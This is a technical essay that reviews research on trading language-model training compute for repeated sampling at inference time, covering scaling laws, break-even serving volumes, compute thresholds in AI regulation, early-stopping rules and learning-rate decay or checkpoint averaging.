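Stopping at step 80,000 saves about 132 billion training tokens. A training token takes as much compute as three generated ones, so the saving equals the compute needed to generate about 396 billion tokens. If two samples from the early checkpoint match one from the finished model, a developer who would have drawn eight samples has to draw 16. That adds eight generated tokens for every output token that reaches a user, so the extra sampling uses up the saving after about 50 billion output tokens, or 100 million answers of 500 tokens. Model size cancels out of the calculation, so the break-even volume is the same for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

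The limit doubles to about 100 billion tokens for a developer who would have drawn four samples and now needs eight. A company that generates 100 billion output tokens a year would reach the lower limit in six months and the higher one in a year.

For TinyLlama, going from 8 samples to 16 breaks even at about 0.7 trillion output tokens, nearly 14 times as many as for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The saving is so much larger because TinyLlama's developers trained it on about 1,800 tokens per parameter, compared with about 107 for Pythia. A developer should therefore not expect the TinyLlama figures to apply to a model with a more usual training run. Even Pythia had about five times the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule suggests, so a run that followed the rule would probably have less training to cut.

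These volumes also assume that the user can pick out a correct answer without extra work. With a weaker verifier, two samples from the early checkpoint would no longer be enough to match one from the finished model, because the finished model would gain more from its samples, as it did in the FineMath experiment.

### Independent evidence

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison. Amer and colleagues promised in their January abstract to release their code, but the abstract they published in *Findings of the ACL* in July omits the promise. The two abstracts otherwise contain the same claims, including the 92% reduction in training compute.

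The nearest independent evidence comes from Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They measured pass@k for Pythia models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a temperature of 1.0 and up to 10,000 samples per problem. They then fitted a curve that relates the pass rate to the training compute C:

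−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^α

The constants E, A and α take different values for each k. The pass rate can't rise above e^(−E), however large C becomes. On GSM8K with one sample, E is about 2, which limits the pass rate to about 14%. By about 100 samples, E has fallen to zero, which removes this limit. The exponent α, which sets how quickly extra training helps, rises from 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 10,000. The fitted pass rate rises with training compute at every k.

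The fit can also estimate the gap between Pythia's two checkpoints at equal k. Going from step 143,000 back to step 80,000 multiplies C by 0.56. If the finished model solves 3% of GSM8K with one sample, the fit predicts 2.7% for the early checkpoint. If the finished model solves 90% with 10,000 samples, the fit predicts about 88%. These small gaps are consistent with Amer and colleagues' finding that the two checkpoints barely differ on GSM8K. The fit also suggests that the finished model is still better, by a margin that would take far more than a few hundred problems to measure.

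This is indirect evidence, since most of the variation in C comes from comparing models of different sizes, and a curve fitted across sizes may not describe what happens within a single run. Schaeffer and colleagues got a closer fit with a formula that treats parameters and training tokens separately. They also excluded some checkpoints that had been trained for extremely long relative to their size and behaved abnormally. In those cases, an earlier checkpoint would have been most likely to beat the finished model at equal k. They did not test programming, where Amer and colleagues found the larger gaps.

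A direct replication on HumanEval would take little compute. A researcher could test every saved step of a Pythia model from 60,000 to 143,000 by generating about 230 million tokens, with 32 samples per problem and the same temperature for all values of k. Comparing neighbouring steps would show how much of the difference between steps 80,000 and 143,000 is due to chance.

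## How many samples replace a given amount of training

On HumanEval, the last 44% of Pythia's training raised the score about as much as doubling the number of samples. Estimating this trade-off for a different model or a different amount of training requires a formula that links training tokens and samples to the score. The published formulas differ on whether the effects of training and sampling add up or whether training also makes each extra sample more useful.

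### Adding a term for samples

Roberts and colleagues extend the loss formula behind the Chinchilla rule with a fourth term, for the number of samples:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a benchmark, using natural logarithms. It is 0 if the model is certain to solve every question and grows as success becomes rarer. E is the floor that L approaches as the other terms shrink, which they do with more parameters (N), more training tokens (D) or more samples (k). The last term is a power law because failure rates over a benchmark often fall as a power law in k. With one sample, the last term equals the constant G, which can be combined with E to give the ordinary loss formula.

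Roberts and colleagues tested 106 small models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks such as elementary science questions. They calculated pass@k from the probability each model gave to the correct answer, without drawing samples. When they fitted the formula to 85 of the models and used it to predict results for the other 21, which had far more training tokens per parameter, the error was 2.8%.

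Stopping a run early changes only the D term. If training stops at a share r of the planned tokens, B/D^β grows to B/(rD)^β. The increase is a deficit, Δ:

Δ = (B/D^β) × (r^(−β) − 1)

Suppose the finished model draws k₀ samples. The early checkpoint matches it with k samples when G/k^γ + Δ = G/k₀^γ, which gives

k = (k₀^(−γ) − Δ/G)^(−1/γ).

G/k^γ cannot fall below zero however many samples the early checkpoint draws, so extra samples can recover at most G/k₀^γ. If Δ is at least that large, the bracket is zero or negative, and no k is enough.

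The table uses the illustrative constants β = γ = 0.5, G = 1.5, B/D^β = 0.3 and E + A/N^α = 0.5. With these values, the finished model would solve about 10% of questions with one output and 26% with eight if all questions were equally hard.

| Training completed | Samples to match 1 from the finished model | To match 8 | To match 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 14 | 563 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 42 | impossible |
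| 10% | 3.1 | impossible | impossible |
| 5% | 11 | impossible | impossible |
| 3% | 487 | impossible | impossible |
| 2.5% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

As training stops earlier, the number of samples needed to replace it rises slowly at first and then very fast, from about 3 at 10% of the run to 11 at 5% and nearly 500 at 3%. The number also depends heavily on how many samples the finished model gets. A half-trained checkpoint needs only two samples to beat one output from the finished model, but 14 to match eight.

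Runs with very many tokens per parameter, such as TinyLlama's, can be stopped early with far fewer extra samples because B/D^β is already small by the end of training. If B/D^β were 0.05 at the end instead of 0.3, a checkpoint from 5% of the way through would need 1.3 samples, not 11, to match one sample from the fully trained model.

"Impossible" should not be taken literally, because any model that gives the correct answer some probability will eventually produce it. The true value of −log(pass@k) therefore goes to zero as k grows, but the formula levels off at E + A/N^α + B/D^β, so it can only hold over a limited range of k. A bracket close to zero means that the number of samples needed is far outside that range.

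The formula probably also understates how much worse a real early checkpoint is than a fully trained model. Roberts and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, to zero by the end of every run. Models usually improve noticeably during that last phase, and a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run has not been through it.

The additive form also implies that the early checkpoint needs proportionally more samples as the finished model samples more. If γ = 0.5 and the early checkpoint needs eight samples to match four from the finished model, it should need 23 to match eight. Pythia's early checkpoint needed about 16, but the gaps in that comparison were only a few problems, too small to rule out the formula.

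### Training makes each sample more useful

The additive formula assumes that a given cut in training adds the same amount to L at every k. Schaeffer and colleagues drop that assumption in their law for Pythia:

−log(pass@k) = E(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

The floor E, the constant C₀ and the exponent α all change with k. (This α is an exponent on training compute, C, and has nothing to do with the α on N above.) On GSM8K, α roughly triples between one sample and 10,000, and on MATH it is higher still at 10,000. The law implies the following effects on the part of −log(pass@k) that training can reduce:

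| Benchmark and samples | α | Reduction from doubling training compute | Reduction from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, k = 1 | 0.12 | 8% | 24% |
| GSM8K, k = 10,000 | 0.38 | 23% | 58% |
| MATH, k = 10,000 | 0.58 | 33% | 74% |

So the more a developer samples, the more each doubling of training compute helps. Doubling would raise a model that solves 3% of GSM8K with one sample to 3.4%, and a model that solves 40% of MATH with 10,000 samples to about 47%. The gain in percentage points shrinks again near 100%. A model that solves 90% of GSM8K with 10,000 samples would reach only 92%.

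Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is why the exponent is steeper on MATH, where the models were still far from perfect. The floor vanishes on GSM8K with enough samples, but on MATH it is still about 0.45 at 10,000 samples, which would cap the pass rate at 64% regardless of training compute.

Reading the table in reverse gives the effect of stopping early. On GSM8K, cutting training compute to a tenth multiplies the reducible part by 1.3 with one sample and by 2.4 with 10,000. On MATH, the factor is 3.8 with 10,000 samples. A cut that looks harmless when both models answer once can therefore leave a proportionally larger gap when both draw many samples.

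Even these figures assume that the developer splits compute well between parameters and tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that their compute law is the best case of a second law with separate terms for parameters and tokens. If the two terms have the same exponent, it is 2α, or about 0.75 for GSM8K at 10,000 samples. Stopping early cuts tokens but not parameters. With that exponent, a tenfold cut in tokens would multiply the reducible part by 3.3 instead of 2.4 in an originally well-balanced run.

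Small pilot runs give poor estimates of these constants. To predict the pass@k of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter Pythia from models trained with less compute, Schaeffer and colleagues needed models with at least about 1/100 of its training compute when k was 1 or 100, and about 1/30 when k was 10,000. They also predicted pass@k from the probability that a model gives to the benchmark's reference solutions. The constants linking that probability to pass@k were stable even when estimated from models with 1/100,000 of the training compute, but the resulting forecasts were only about as accurate as the others. Measuring the probability takes one forward pass per problem, so a developer could track it at every checkpoint without drawing any samples. These results come from a single family of models.

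### A limit set by the task

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives a similar interaction from a model simple enough to solve on paper. The learner is a linear formula on top of fixed features, much like a network with only its last layer trained. Every question has a true average answer, which is a number, and a hidden precision that determines how tightly individual answers cluster around that average. A few questions have very low precision, so their answers scatter widely. The learner is trained on one individual answer per question. The test draws k fresh answers to a new question, and the learner passes if at least one lands within a fixed distance of its prediction.

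In a language model, the outputs vary and the correct answer is fixed, rather than the reverse. Levi shows that this swap changes the constants but not the exponents.

The failure rate in this model is roughly the sum of two power laws in k. The first exponent, b*, depends only on how many very imprecise questions the task contains, so training can't change it. The second is inversely proportional to the learner's average squared error, so it rises with training. At large k the term that shrinks more slowly dominates, so the measured exponent is the smaller of the two. Early in training, many moderately difficult questions behave like hard ones because the learner's predictions are still far off. Training makes these questions easier until the only hard ones left are those that are hard for any learner.

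If failures fall as k^(−b), where k is the number of samples, halving them takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples. That is 16 times as many at b = 0.25, four times at b = 0.5 and twice at b = 1. If training raises b from 0.25 to 0.5, each further halving therefore takes four times as many samples instead of 16.

Levi's rule is to train until the exponent stops rising and then put further compute into more attempts. A developer can find this point by measuring pass@k at successive checkpoints and plotting the failure rate against k on logarithmic axes. While the lines get steeper from one checkpoint to the next, training is still increasing the benefit of extra samples. Once the lines are parallel, more training only lowers the failure rate by the same factor at every k.

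The rule needs adjusting for a model with users. Levi's budget adds the compute for training to the compute for k attempts, counting the attempts only once. In deployment, the budget has to include attempts at every question users will ask, so the best stopping point comes later.

The evidence for the rule is modest. The exponent rose and then levelled off in simulations and in an image-labelling task where people disagreed about the labels. It did the same in a small GSM8K experiment, in which one of Google's Flan-T5 models wrote solutions and a much smaller one learned from between 10 and 6,309 of them. Levi's model also assumes a perfect verifier and fixed difficulty, although a stronger architecture might make the same task effectively easier. It also can't account for a pass@k that falls with more training, as Cobbe and colleagues saw at a hundred guesses.

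### When a scoring model picks the answer

Halder and Pehlevan study the same trade for a system that has to choose one answer using a reward model. Their learner also predicts numbers. For any question, its predictions form a bell curve with spread s, centred a distance d from the truth. More training mostly reduces d. If the reward model is perfect and the system always returns the prediction with the best score, the average squared error for large k is

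error = π × s² × e^(d²/s²) / k².

The error falls as 1/k² because the nearest of k random draws usually lies at a distance proportional to 1/k, and the error is that distance squared. Rearranging the formula shows that the number of samples needed to reach a given error is proportional to e^(d²/(2s²)). Compared with a learner whose predictions centre on the truth, a learner that is off by one spread needs 1.6 times as many samples, by two spreads 7.4 times as many, and by three spreads 90 times as many. Replacing training with sampling therefore takes few extra samples if the model already produces the correct answer fairly often, but a very large number otherwise.

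When the scorer is perfect and the learner already has plenty of data, doubling the samples cuts the error to a quarter, while doubling the data barely changes it. Halder and Pehlevan also show that extra data helps more than extra samples when the system follows the reward model's scores more loosely. The advantage of sampling shrinks as the task gets harder, meaning noisier. They tested the theory on GSM8K with two small language models and a strong reward model that scores each step. The error again fell as a power law in the number of samples k, but with a different exponent, and they describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative.

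### Exchange rates in larger systems

Researchers measured this trade before applying it to language models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, on the board game Hex. AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, and a longer search takes more compute but usually finds better moves. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let Jones cut search compute about fifteenfold at the same playing strength, until the search covered only a single position.

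Jones had expected to need much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that a search only has to find a good move for one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. In a second result, which resembles repeated sampling, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games, as would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won.

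*Trading off Compute in Training and Inference* (Epoch AI, 2023) extended the Hex experiment. For weak players, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about 40 times as much search. Close to perfect play, cutting it by a factor of 40 required only about 13 times as much search, and at perfect play there was no tradeoff.

In the same report, Epoch AI estimated how much inference compute could replace training compute for language models, using several techniques that included repeated sampling. For most language tasks, it expected a tenfold cut in training compute to require 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, as in programming with tests or formal proofs, it expected a cut of 1,000 to 10,000 times in training compute to require 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute. Epoch AI had low confidence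 in that last estimate, which extrapolates results from DeepMind's AlphaCode over twice the range of the data. On a set of mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping even with perfect checking.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) gives newer figures in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He grouped published test results by the models' estimated training compute and averaged the ten highest scores at each level of token use. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOPs needed 111,300 output tokens across all the questions to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

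Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts give a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both factors fall within Epoch AI's range of 10 to 100, though with the smaller one, replacing the same amount of training takes noticeably less inference.

| System | Cut in training compute | Extra inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 2021 | 10 times | 15 times the search compute |
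| Most language tasks, 2023 | 10 times | 10 to 100 times the compute |
| Programming contests with ten submissions, 2023 | 10 times | 28 times the compute |
| Tasks with cheap checking, 2023 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times the compute |
| GPQA Diamond, 2026 | 10 times | 14 times the tokens |

If Pythia's rate of two samples for a 44% cut in training held up to a tenfold cut, replacing the lost training would take about 16 times as many samples. The Hex and GPQA figures agree with this but measure different things, since extra inference means a longer search in Hex and longer reasoning on GPQA. Ruiloba Portilla notes that his data don't cover repeated sampling.

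The factor of 14.4 is also measured in tokens, not FLOPs. If both groups of models followed the Chinchilla rule, the ones with ten times the training compute would be about 3.2 times as large and use 3.2 times as much compute per token. Measured in compute, the factor would then drop to about 4.6. This reduction doesn't apply to an early checkpoint, because it is as large as the finished model.

Release dates could push the estimate the other way. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, so if the low-compute group contains more recent models, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute actually takes more than 14 times as much sampling.

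Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, supports the idea that training makes inference more productive. The models came out on the same day, and the larger had about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as fast with extra tokens as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. Each of these rates comes from only two settings of reasoning effort, so one odd score could change it a lot.

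### Laws that count training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. A US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, together with a test of the company's revenue. Regulators favor compute because they can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

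If samples can replace training, a model can stay below the European compute threshold and still perform like one trained above it. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs but stops at 56% of it, as with Pythia, which leaves the total at 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If the tradeoff were the same as Pythia's, the model would match the fully trained one on programming problems with twice as many samples.

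*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a larger example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. The example follows from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), that using ten times as much inference is equivalent to using 10^0.7, or about five, times as much training compute. Using 10,000 times as much inference is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^2.8, which takes 10^24 FLOPs to 10^26.8.

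Epoch AI estimated that a gain that large is realistic only for tasks whose answers are easy to check. For most language tasks, it expected a single technique to replace about one factor of ten in training compute, and a combination of techniques to replace two or three factors of ten. One factor of ten is still enough for a model trained with 10^24 operations to match one trained at the European threshold of 10^25.

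Replacing training with sampling most benefits someone with only a few questions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOPs under the Chinchilla rule has about 90 billion parameters, and generating 1.6 million tokens with it takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOPs. That is less than a ten-millionth of the compute the developer saves by not training to 10^25 FLOPs. The break-even volume limits how far a popular chatbot can rely on sampling, but it would hardly matter to a group that wanted answers to a handful of dangerous questions. Ord expects this kind of use to appear first.

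One proposed remedy, from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), is to include inference in any compute measure of performance, because training and inference compute substitute for each other. Forethought's essay objects that current thresholds regulate a dangerous object, whereas the amount of inference depends on how each user runs the model and is unknown at release. A regulator would also need a different exchange rate between training and inference for each kind of task. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos likewise say that the equivalence in their own example could change from task to task. They nonetheless defend thresholds as an imperfect but easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

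Ord's position softened between the February essay, which said that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach", and the October report, which says that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Models with more training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. The report suggests testing models with a large inference budget, and possibly adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to make use of long reasoning. The code of practice for the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account, but this requirement doesn't cover a model below the threshold unless regulators have designated it on other grounds.

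Ruiloba Portilla also concludes that thresholds remain useful. In his data, models with more training compute scored higher at every level of token use, and scores levelled off as tokens increased. He worries more that developers will use heavy inference to write training data for the next model, which might then match a larger one without extra inference. MIRI's proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOPs. The GPQA figures suggest that a model trained at that limit could match one trained with ten times as much compute, at least on that test.

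*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats training thresholds as a necessary first screen and considers what could govern a model after training. Of twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use. None of them is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own computers, and the ratings cover models that commercial providers serve. The mechanisms would largely fail to reach a group that downloads a model trained below the threshold and draws thousands of samples on its own hardware.

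## Deciding when to stop a training run

A developer must decide whether to stop a run early without knowing how the finished model would score. Amer and colleagues propose a rule that forecasts the final score from the checkpoints so far and ends training once the current checkpoint, sampled a few times per question, reaches that score. Ordinary early stopping is simpler and ends a run when the score has not improved for a set number of checks, called the patience.

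### The rule step by step

The developer chooses the planned training budget, B, and the patience, p, in advance. At each new checkpoint, the rule has five steps:

1. Score the checkpoint on a validation set with one output per question.
2. Leave the score out of the forecast if it is below the best score so far. Scores jump up and down between checkpoints, and this filter keeps only the rising part of the curve.
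3. Fit the curve a(1 − e^(−bx)) + c to the remaining scores, where x is the training compute used so far, c is the starting score, a is the total gain and b sets how quickly the gain levels off. Setting x = B gives the forecast of the final score. The curve has three unknowns, so it needs at least three points.
4. Find the smallest k with which the checkpoint reaches the forecast, using a sigmoid to predict scores at larger k. Training this far and testing with k samples must also take less compute than finishing the run and testing with one.
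5. Once the best score with extra samples has reached the forecast, count the checks that bring no new best. After p such checks, stop and return the checkpoint with the best score.

The table applies the rule to one run with invented numbers and a patience of 2. The rule cannot make a forecast until 20% of the run is complete, because the filter discards the score at 15%.

| Training done | One output | Kept for the fit | Forecast of final score | Smallest k | Score with that k |
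|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | yes | | | |
| 10% | 9.0% | yes | | | |
| 15% | 8.0% | no | | | |
| 20% | 12.3% | yes | 15.0% | 3 | 16.4% |
| 25% | 13.2% | yes | 15.0% | 2 | 15.6% |
| 30% | 13.8% | yes | 15.0% | 2 | 16.1% |

The curve through the three kept scores has a = 13.5, b = 0.081 and c = 1.5, with x in percent of the run, so the forecast is 15.0%. At 20% of the run, two samples give 14.6%, below the forecast, and three give 16.4%. The next two checkpoints reach the forecast with only two samples, but neither beats 16.4%. Both count as checks without improvement, so the rule stops training at 30% of the run and returns the checkpoint from 20%.

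Choosing the checkpoint that needs three samples is probably a mistake. The checkpoint at 30% needs only two, so it takes up to a third less compute to serve, and the developer has already trained it. The mistake comes from comparing scores measured at different k. As a checkpoint improves, the smallest sufficient k falls, and the score at that k can fall too. Comparing all checkpoints at the same k would fix this.

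### Results on TinyLlama

Amer and colleagues applied the rule to TinyLlama's public checkpoints with a patience of 10. The gains below are measured against the finished model's score with one output.

| | HumanEval: training saved | HumanEval: gain | DROP: training saved | DROP: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 90.7% | +0.6 points | 87.0% | +1.0 points |
| Without the filter | 56.8% | +2.05 points | 72.7% | +2.08 points |

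The filter saves more training, which they present as an improvement, but without it the rule trained more than four times as far on HumanEval and returned a better model. Whether to use the filter depends on how much the model will be used. The 0.6-point gain on HumanEval with eight samples amounts to one problem, and the finished model still leads by 2.4 points when it also draws eight samples.

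Amer and colleagues also tested ordinary early stopping on HumanEval, choosing the checkpoint by its single-output score and then sampling eight outputs from it. A patience of 8 or 10 saved 93.28% of training, but the checkpoint's pass@8 was 1.42 points below the finished model's single-output score. A patience of 20 saved 70.24%, and the checkpoint's pass@8 was 0.19 points above that score. With a patience of 50, the run never stopped early. They conclude that ordinary early stopping either stops too soon or saves too little.

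The comparison is biased towards Amer and colleagues' rule, however. Ordinary early stopping chose a checkpoint by one measure, and they scored it by another. Their own rule picks the checkpoint with the best score under extra sampling, and they report that same score as the result. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The two methods differ by 2 points at roughly 90% saved, so luck could explain much of the gap.

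The savings may also leave out some training. Amer and colleagues report the same 93.28% for patience values of 8 and 10, although a run with the higher patience trains for two more checks. This is only possible if they count compute up to the checkpoint returned. If they count their own rule's savings the same way, the 90.7% leaves out the training done while waiting for the patience to run out.

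### How the rule can go wrong

A forecast from the first tenth of a run depends on few scores, and on HumanEval one problem can change it completely. In the ordinary early stopping experiment, the selected checkpoints at 2.1%, 4.2% and 6.7% of TinyLlama's run solved 8, 9 and 10 problems with one output per problem. The curve through these three points predicts a final score of 9.0%, close to the actual 9.15%. If the last checkpoint had solved 9 problems, the curve would have flattened at 5.5%. If it had solved 11, the scores would have been rising at an increasing rate, and the curve would have had no ceiling. A real fit would also include earlier checkpoints, but they do little to determine where the curve levels off.

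Amer and colleagues show that the curve fits well, with a relative error at the final checkpoint of −1.8% on HumanEval and +0.4% on DROP. But they fitted it to checkpoints from the whole run, including the end, so the good fit shows that the curve has a suitable shape but does not test a forecast made at 9% of the run.

The filter keeps only scores that match or beat the previous best, so it selects for lucky scores. This tends to push the forecast up, which is the safer error because it delays stopping. The filter can also hide a plateau. A series of tied scores is often the first sign that a model has stopped improving, and ties are common with only 164 problems. Amer and colleagues first describe the filter as keeping ties, but then say they used a strict rule, which would drop them.

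**The compute test.** Step 4 compares training compute plus one test run for each model. Testing takes so little compute that the condition almost never matters. At 90.7% saved, it would allow TinyLlama about 65 million samples on every HumanEval problem. The test should use the number of tokens the developer expects to serve. In the notation of the break-even formula, the largest affordable inference multiplier is

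λ ≤ 1 + 3(1 − r)D/V.

If TinyLlama is stopped at 9.3% of its 2 trillion training tokens and there are 1 trillion output tokens to serve, λ can be at most 6.4. Eight samples would take more compute overall than finishing the run, so under the rule training should continue until six samples are enough to match the fully trained model.

Amer and colleagues describe the scores that guide the rule as validation scores, but for TinyLlama they fit the curves to HumanEval and DROP and report the savings on the same benchmarks. They also chose the patience on HumanEval, where they found that a value of about 10 best balanced the gain in pass@16 against the compute saved. The HumanEval savings therefore come from the same benchmark they used to set the patience and decide when to stop. DROP is a partial check, since the same patience worked there, but they still used DROP scores to decide when to stop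 that run.

A better test would split the problems, using one part to decide when to stop and the other to measure the result. HumanEval is too small to split comfortably, so a developer could use one benchmark for the decision and another to report the result. Using two benchmarks would also show whether a checkpoint that is good enough at one task is good enough at others.

### Why a mid-run checkpoint is handicapped

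The rule treats a checkpoint from partway through a long run as if it were the end of a shorter run. The partway checkpoint is usually worse than the end of a shorter run, because the learning rate (the size of each training step) has not yet fallen to its final value.

Each step follows a batch of text that represents the whole training set imperfectly, so part of every move is noise. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, use a simple model of this. For a single parameter, it comes down to

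new error = (1 − ηh) × old error + η × noise,

where η is the learning rate and h measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. A high learning rate removes the old error faster but adds more noise. If η stays constant for long enough, the parameter ends up bouncing around its best value, and the extra loss from the bouncing is roughly proportional to η. Developers therefore start with a high learning rate to make fast progress and lower it at the end so that the model can settle.

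Many developers lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly from its peak, then faster, and flattens out near the planned end of the run. If the curve ends at zero, the learning rate is still 98% of its peak at 9.3% of the run and 41% at 56%. A checkpoint saved at either point has not gone through the final stage of training, when a low learning rate lets the weights settle. A developer who had planned a shorter run from the start would have lowered the learning rate to zero by then and obtained a better model for the same training compute.

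Stopping a cosine-schedule run early gives a worse model than planning the schedule for the shorter length. Hoffmann and colleagues, who proposed the Chinchilla rule, noticed this in 2022. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) confirmed it with a 210-million-parameter model in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. At every training length they checked, the best model came from the cosine schedule planned for that length. Meterez and colleagues found the same when they tuned a separate cosine run for each doubling of training data, from 1 to 32 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The longest run's intermediate checkpoints were far worse than the final models of the shorter runs.

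Comparisons that use raw checkpoints therefore probably underestimate how well stopping early can work. An early checkpoint might need fewer samples to match the finished model if it had been through its own decay, the phase in which the learning rate falls.

The learning rate also affects the forecast. If a run holds its learning rate constant until the end and then lowers it, the score rises sharply in the last stretch. A curve fitted to earlier checkpoints cannot predict that rise, so the forecast is too low. The rule then stops the run at a checkpoint that matches the forecast, even though the finished model would have scored higher.

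### Lowering the learning rate on a branch

A warmup-stable-decay schedule lets a developer stop at any point. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls to zero or near it at the end. Since the long middle part doesn't depend on when the run will end, the developer can take any checkpoint from it and start the decay there. Hägele and colleagues used this schedule with the decay over the last 20% of each run, and the results matched their best runs with a cosine schedule almost exactly. Their 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, had an average benchmark score of 46.23, compared with 46.26 with a cosine schedule. Scores on some benchmarks improved noticeably when the decay began, but others did not.

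The developer can test a learning-rate decay on a copy of the run while the main run continues. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, did this while training an open Japanese model with 8.6 billion parameters. They kept the main run at a constant learning rate and branched off three copies, whose decays ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Benchmark scores rose quickly after each decay began. Each decay took 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens, so the two branches they did not keep added less than 7% to the training compute of that phase.

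Branching a learning-rate decay from an early checkpoint also adds little compute. If a developer stopped TinyLlama's constant-rate phase at 9.3% of its 2 trillion tokens and used a fifth of the shortened run for the decay, the decay would take about 46 billion tokens and bring the total to 11.6% of the full run. The developer should keep the checkpoint from before the decay, because continuing from a decayed model is inefficient. The decayed model's learning rate is too low for much further progress, and Hägele and colleagues report that raising it again makes the loss jump and recover only slowly.

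The best share of a run to spend on the decay depends on the run's length. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, the benefit of a longer decay levelled off at about 20% of the run, but on a long run of 20 billion tokens, 5% nearly matched cosine. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a similar pattern from a simplified model of learning. When a warmup-stable-decay schedule is the right choice and the run is long enough, the best share is proportional to N^(−κ), where N is the length of the run and κ is a constant below 1/2. Cutting a run to a tenth of its length therefore raises the best share by at most a factor of about 3.2, so a developer who planned a 5% decay for the full run might need as much as 16% for the short one.

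The shape of the learning rate decay also affects the final model. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model with different decay shapes and data orderings. Compared with shapes that lowered the learning rate early, shapes that kept it high for longer produced copies that varied more, but the average of their parameters was closer to a better-trained reference model. The best single models came from shapes in between, such as one that drops the learning rate quickly at first and then more slowly.

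A developer choosing between training recipes may not need to decay the learning rate for every candidate. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared different warmup lengths in runs with a constant learning rate, and adding a decay afterwards left their ranking largely unchanged. But to decide when to stop, the developer needs to know whether the early checkpoint's score reaches a particular target, and measuring that score takes a decay or a good substitute for one.

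### Averaging checkpoints instead

Averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints is such a substitute, and it requires no extra training. Each checkpoint is off target in a somewhat different direction, so much of the noise cancels. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show why this resembles lowering the learning rate. Take four checkpoints in a row, θ₀ to θ₃, and call the changes between them u₁, u₂ and u₃. Their average is

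θ₀ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃.

Averaging checkpoints equally gives later changes less influence, as if the learning rate had fallen linearly. Unequal averaging weights can imitate other decay shapes. The match is approximate because training with a lower learning rate would have changed the model differently.

In early work, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints greatly improved models trained at a constant learning rate but did not fully match decaying the rate. On a cosine run, averaged mid-run checkpoints were about as good as shorter cosine runs planned for those lengths. A developer already using a cosine schedule can therefore make up much of an early checkpoint's disadvantage by averaging it with copies saved around the same time.

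Later studies found that averaging parameters can come close to or beat decaying the learning rate. Meterez and colleagues kept a running average that gave more weight to recent parameters and covered a longer stretch as training went on, with half of its weight on about the last 4% of the run so far. With this average, a single run at a constant learning rate came close to separately tuned cosine runs at nearly every length. They tested only models with 150 and 300 million parameters. Tian and colleagues used a model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for each token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant rate, they trained it on another 400 billion, either decaying the rate or keeping it constant and then averaging checkpoints. The best averaged model beat the best decayed one by 1.3 points on average across benchmarks and by 2.4 points on HumanEval. The amount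 of training the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it.

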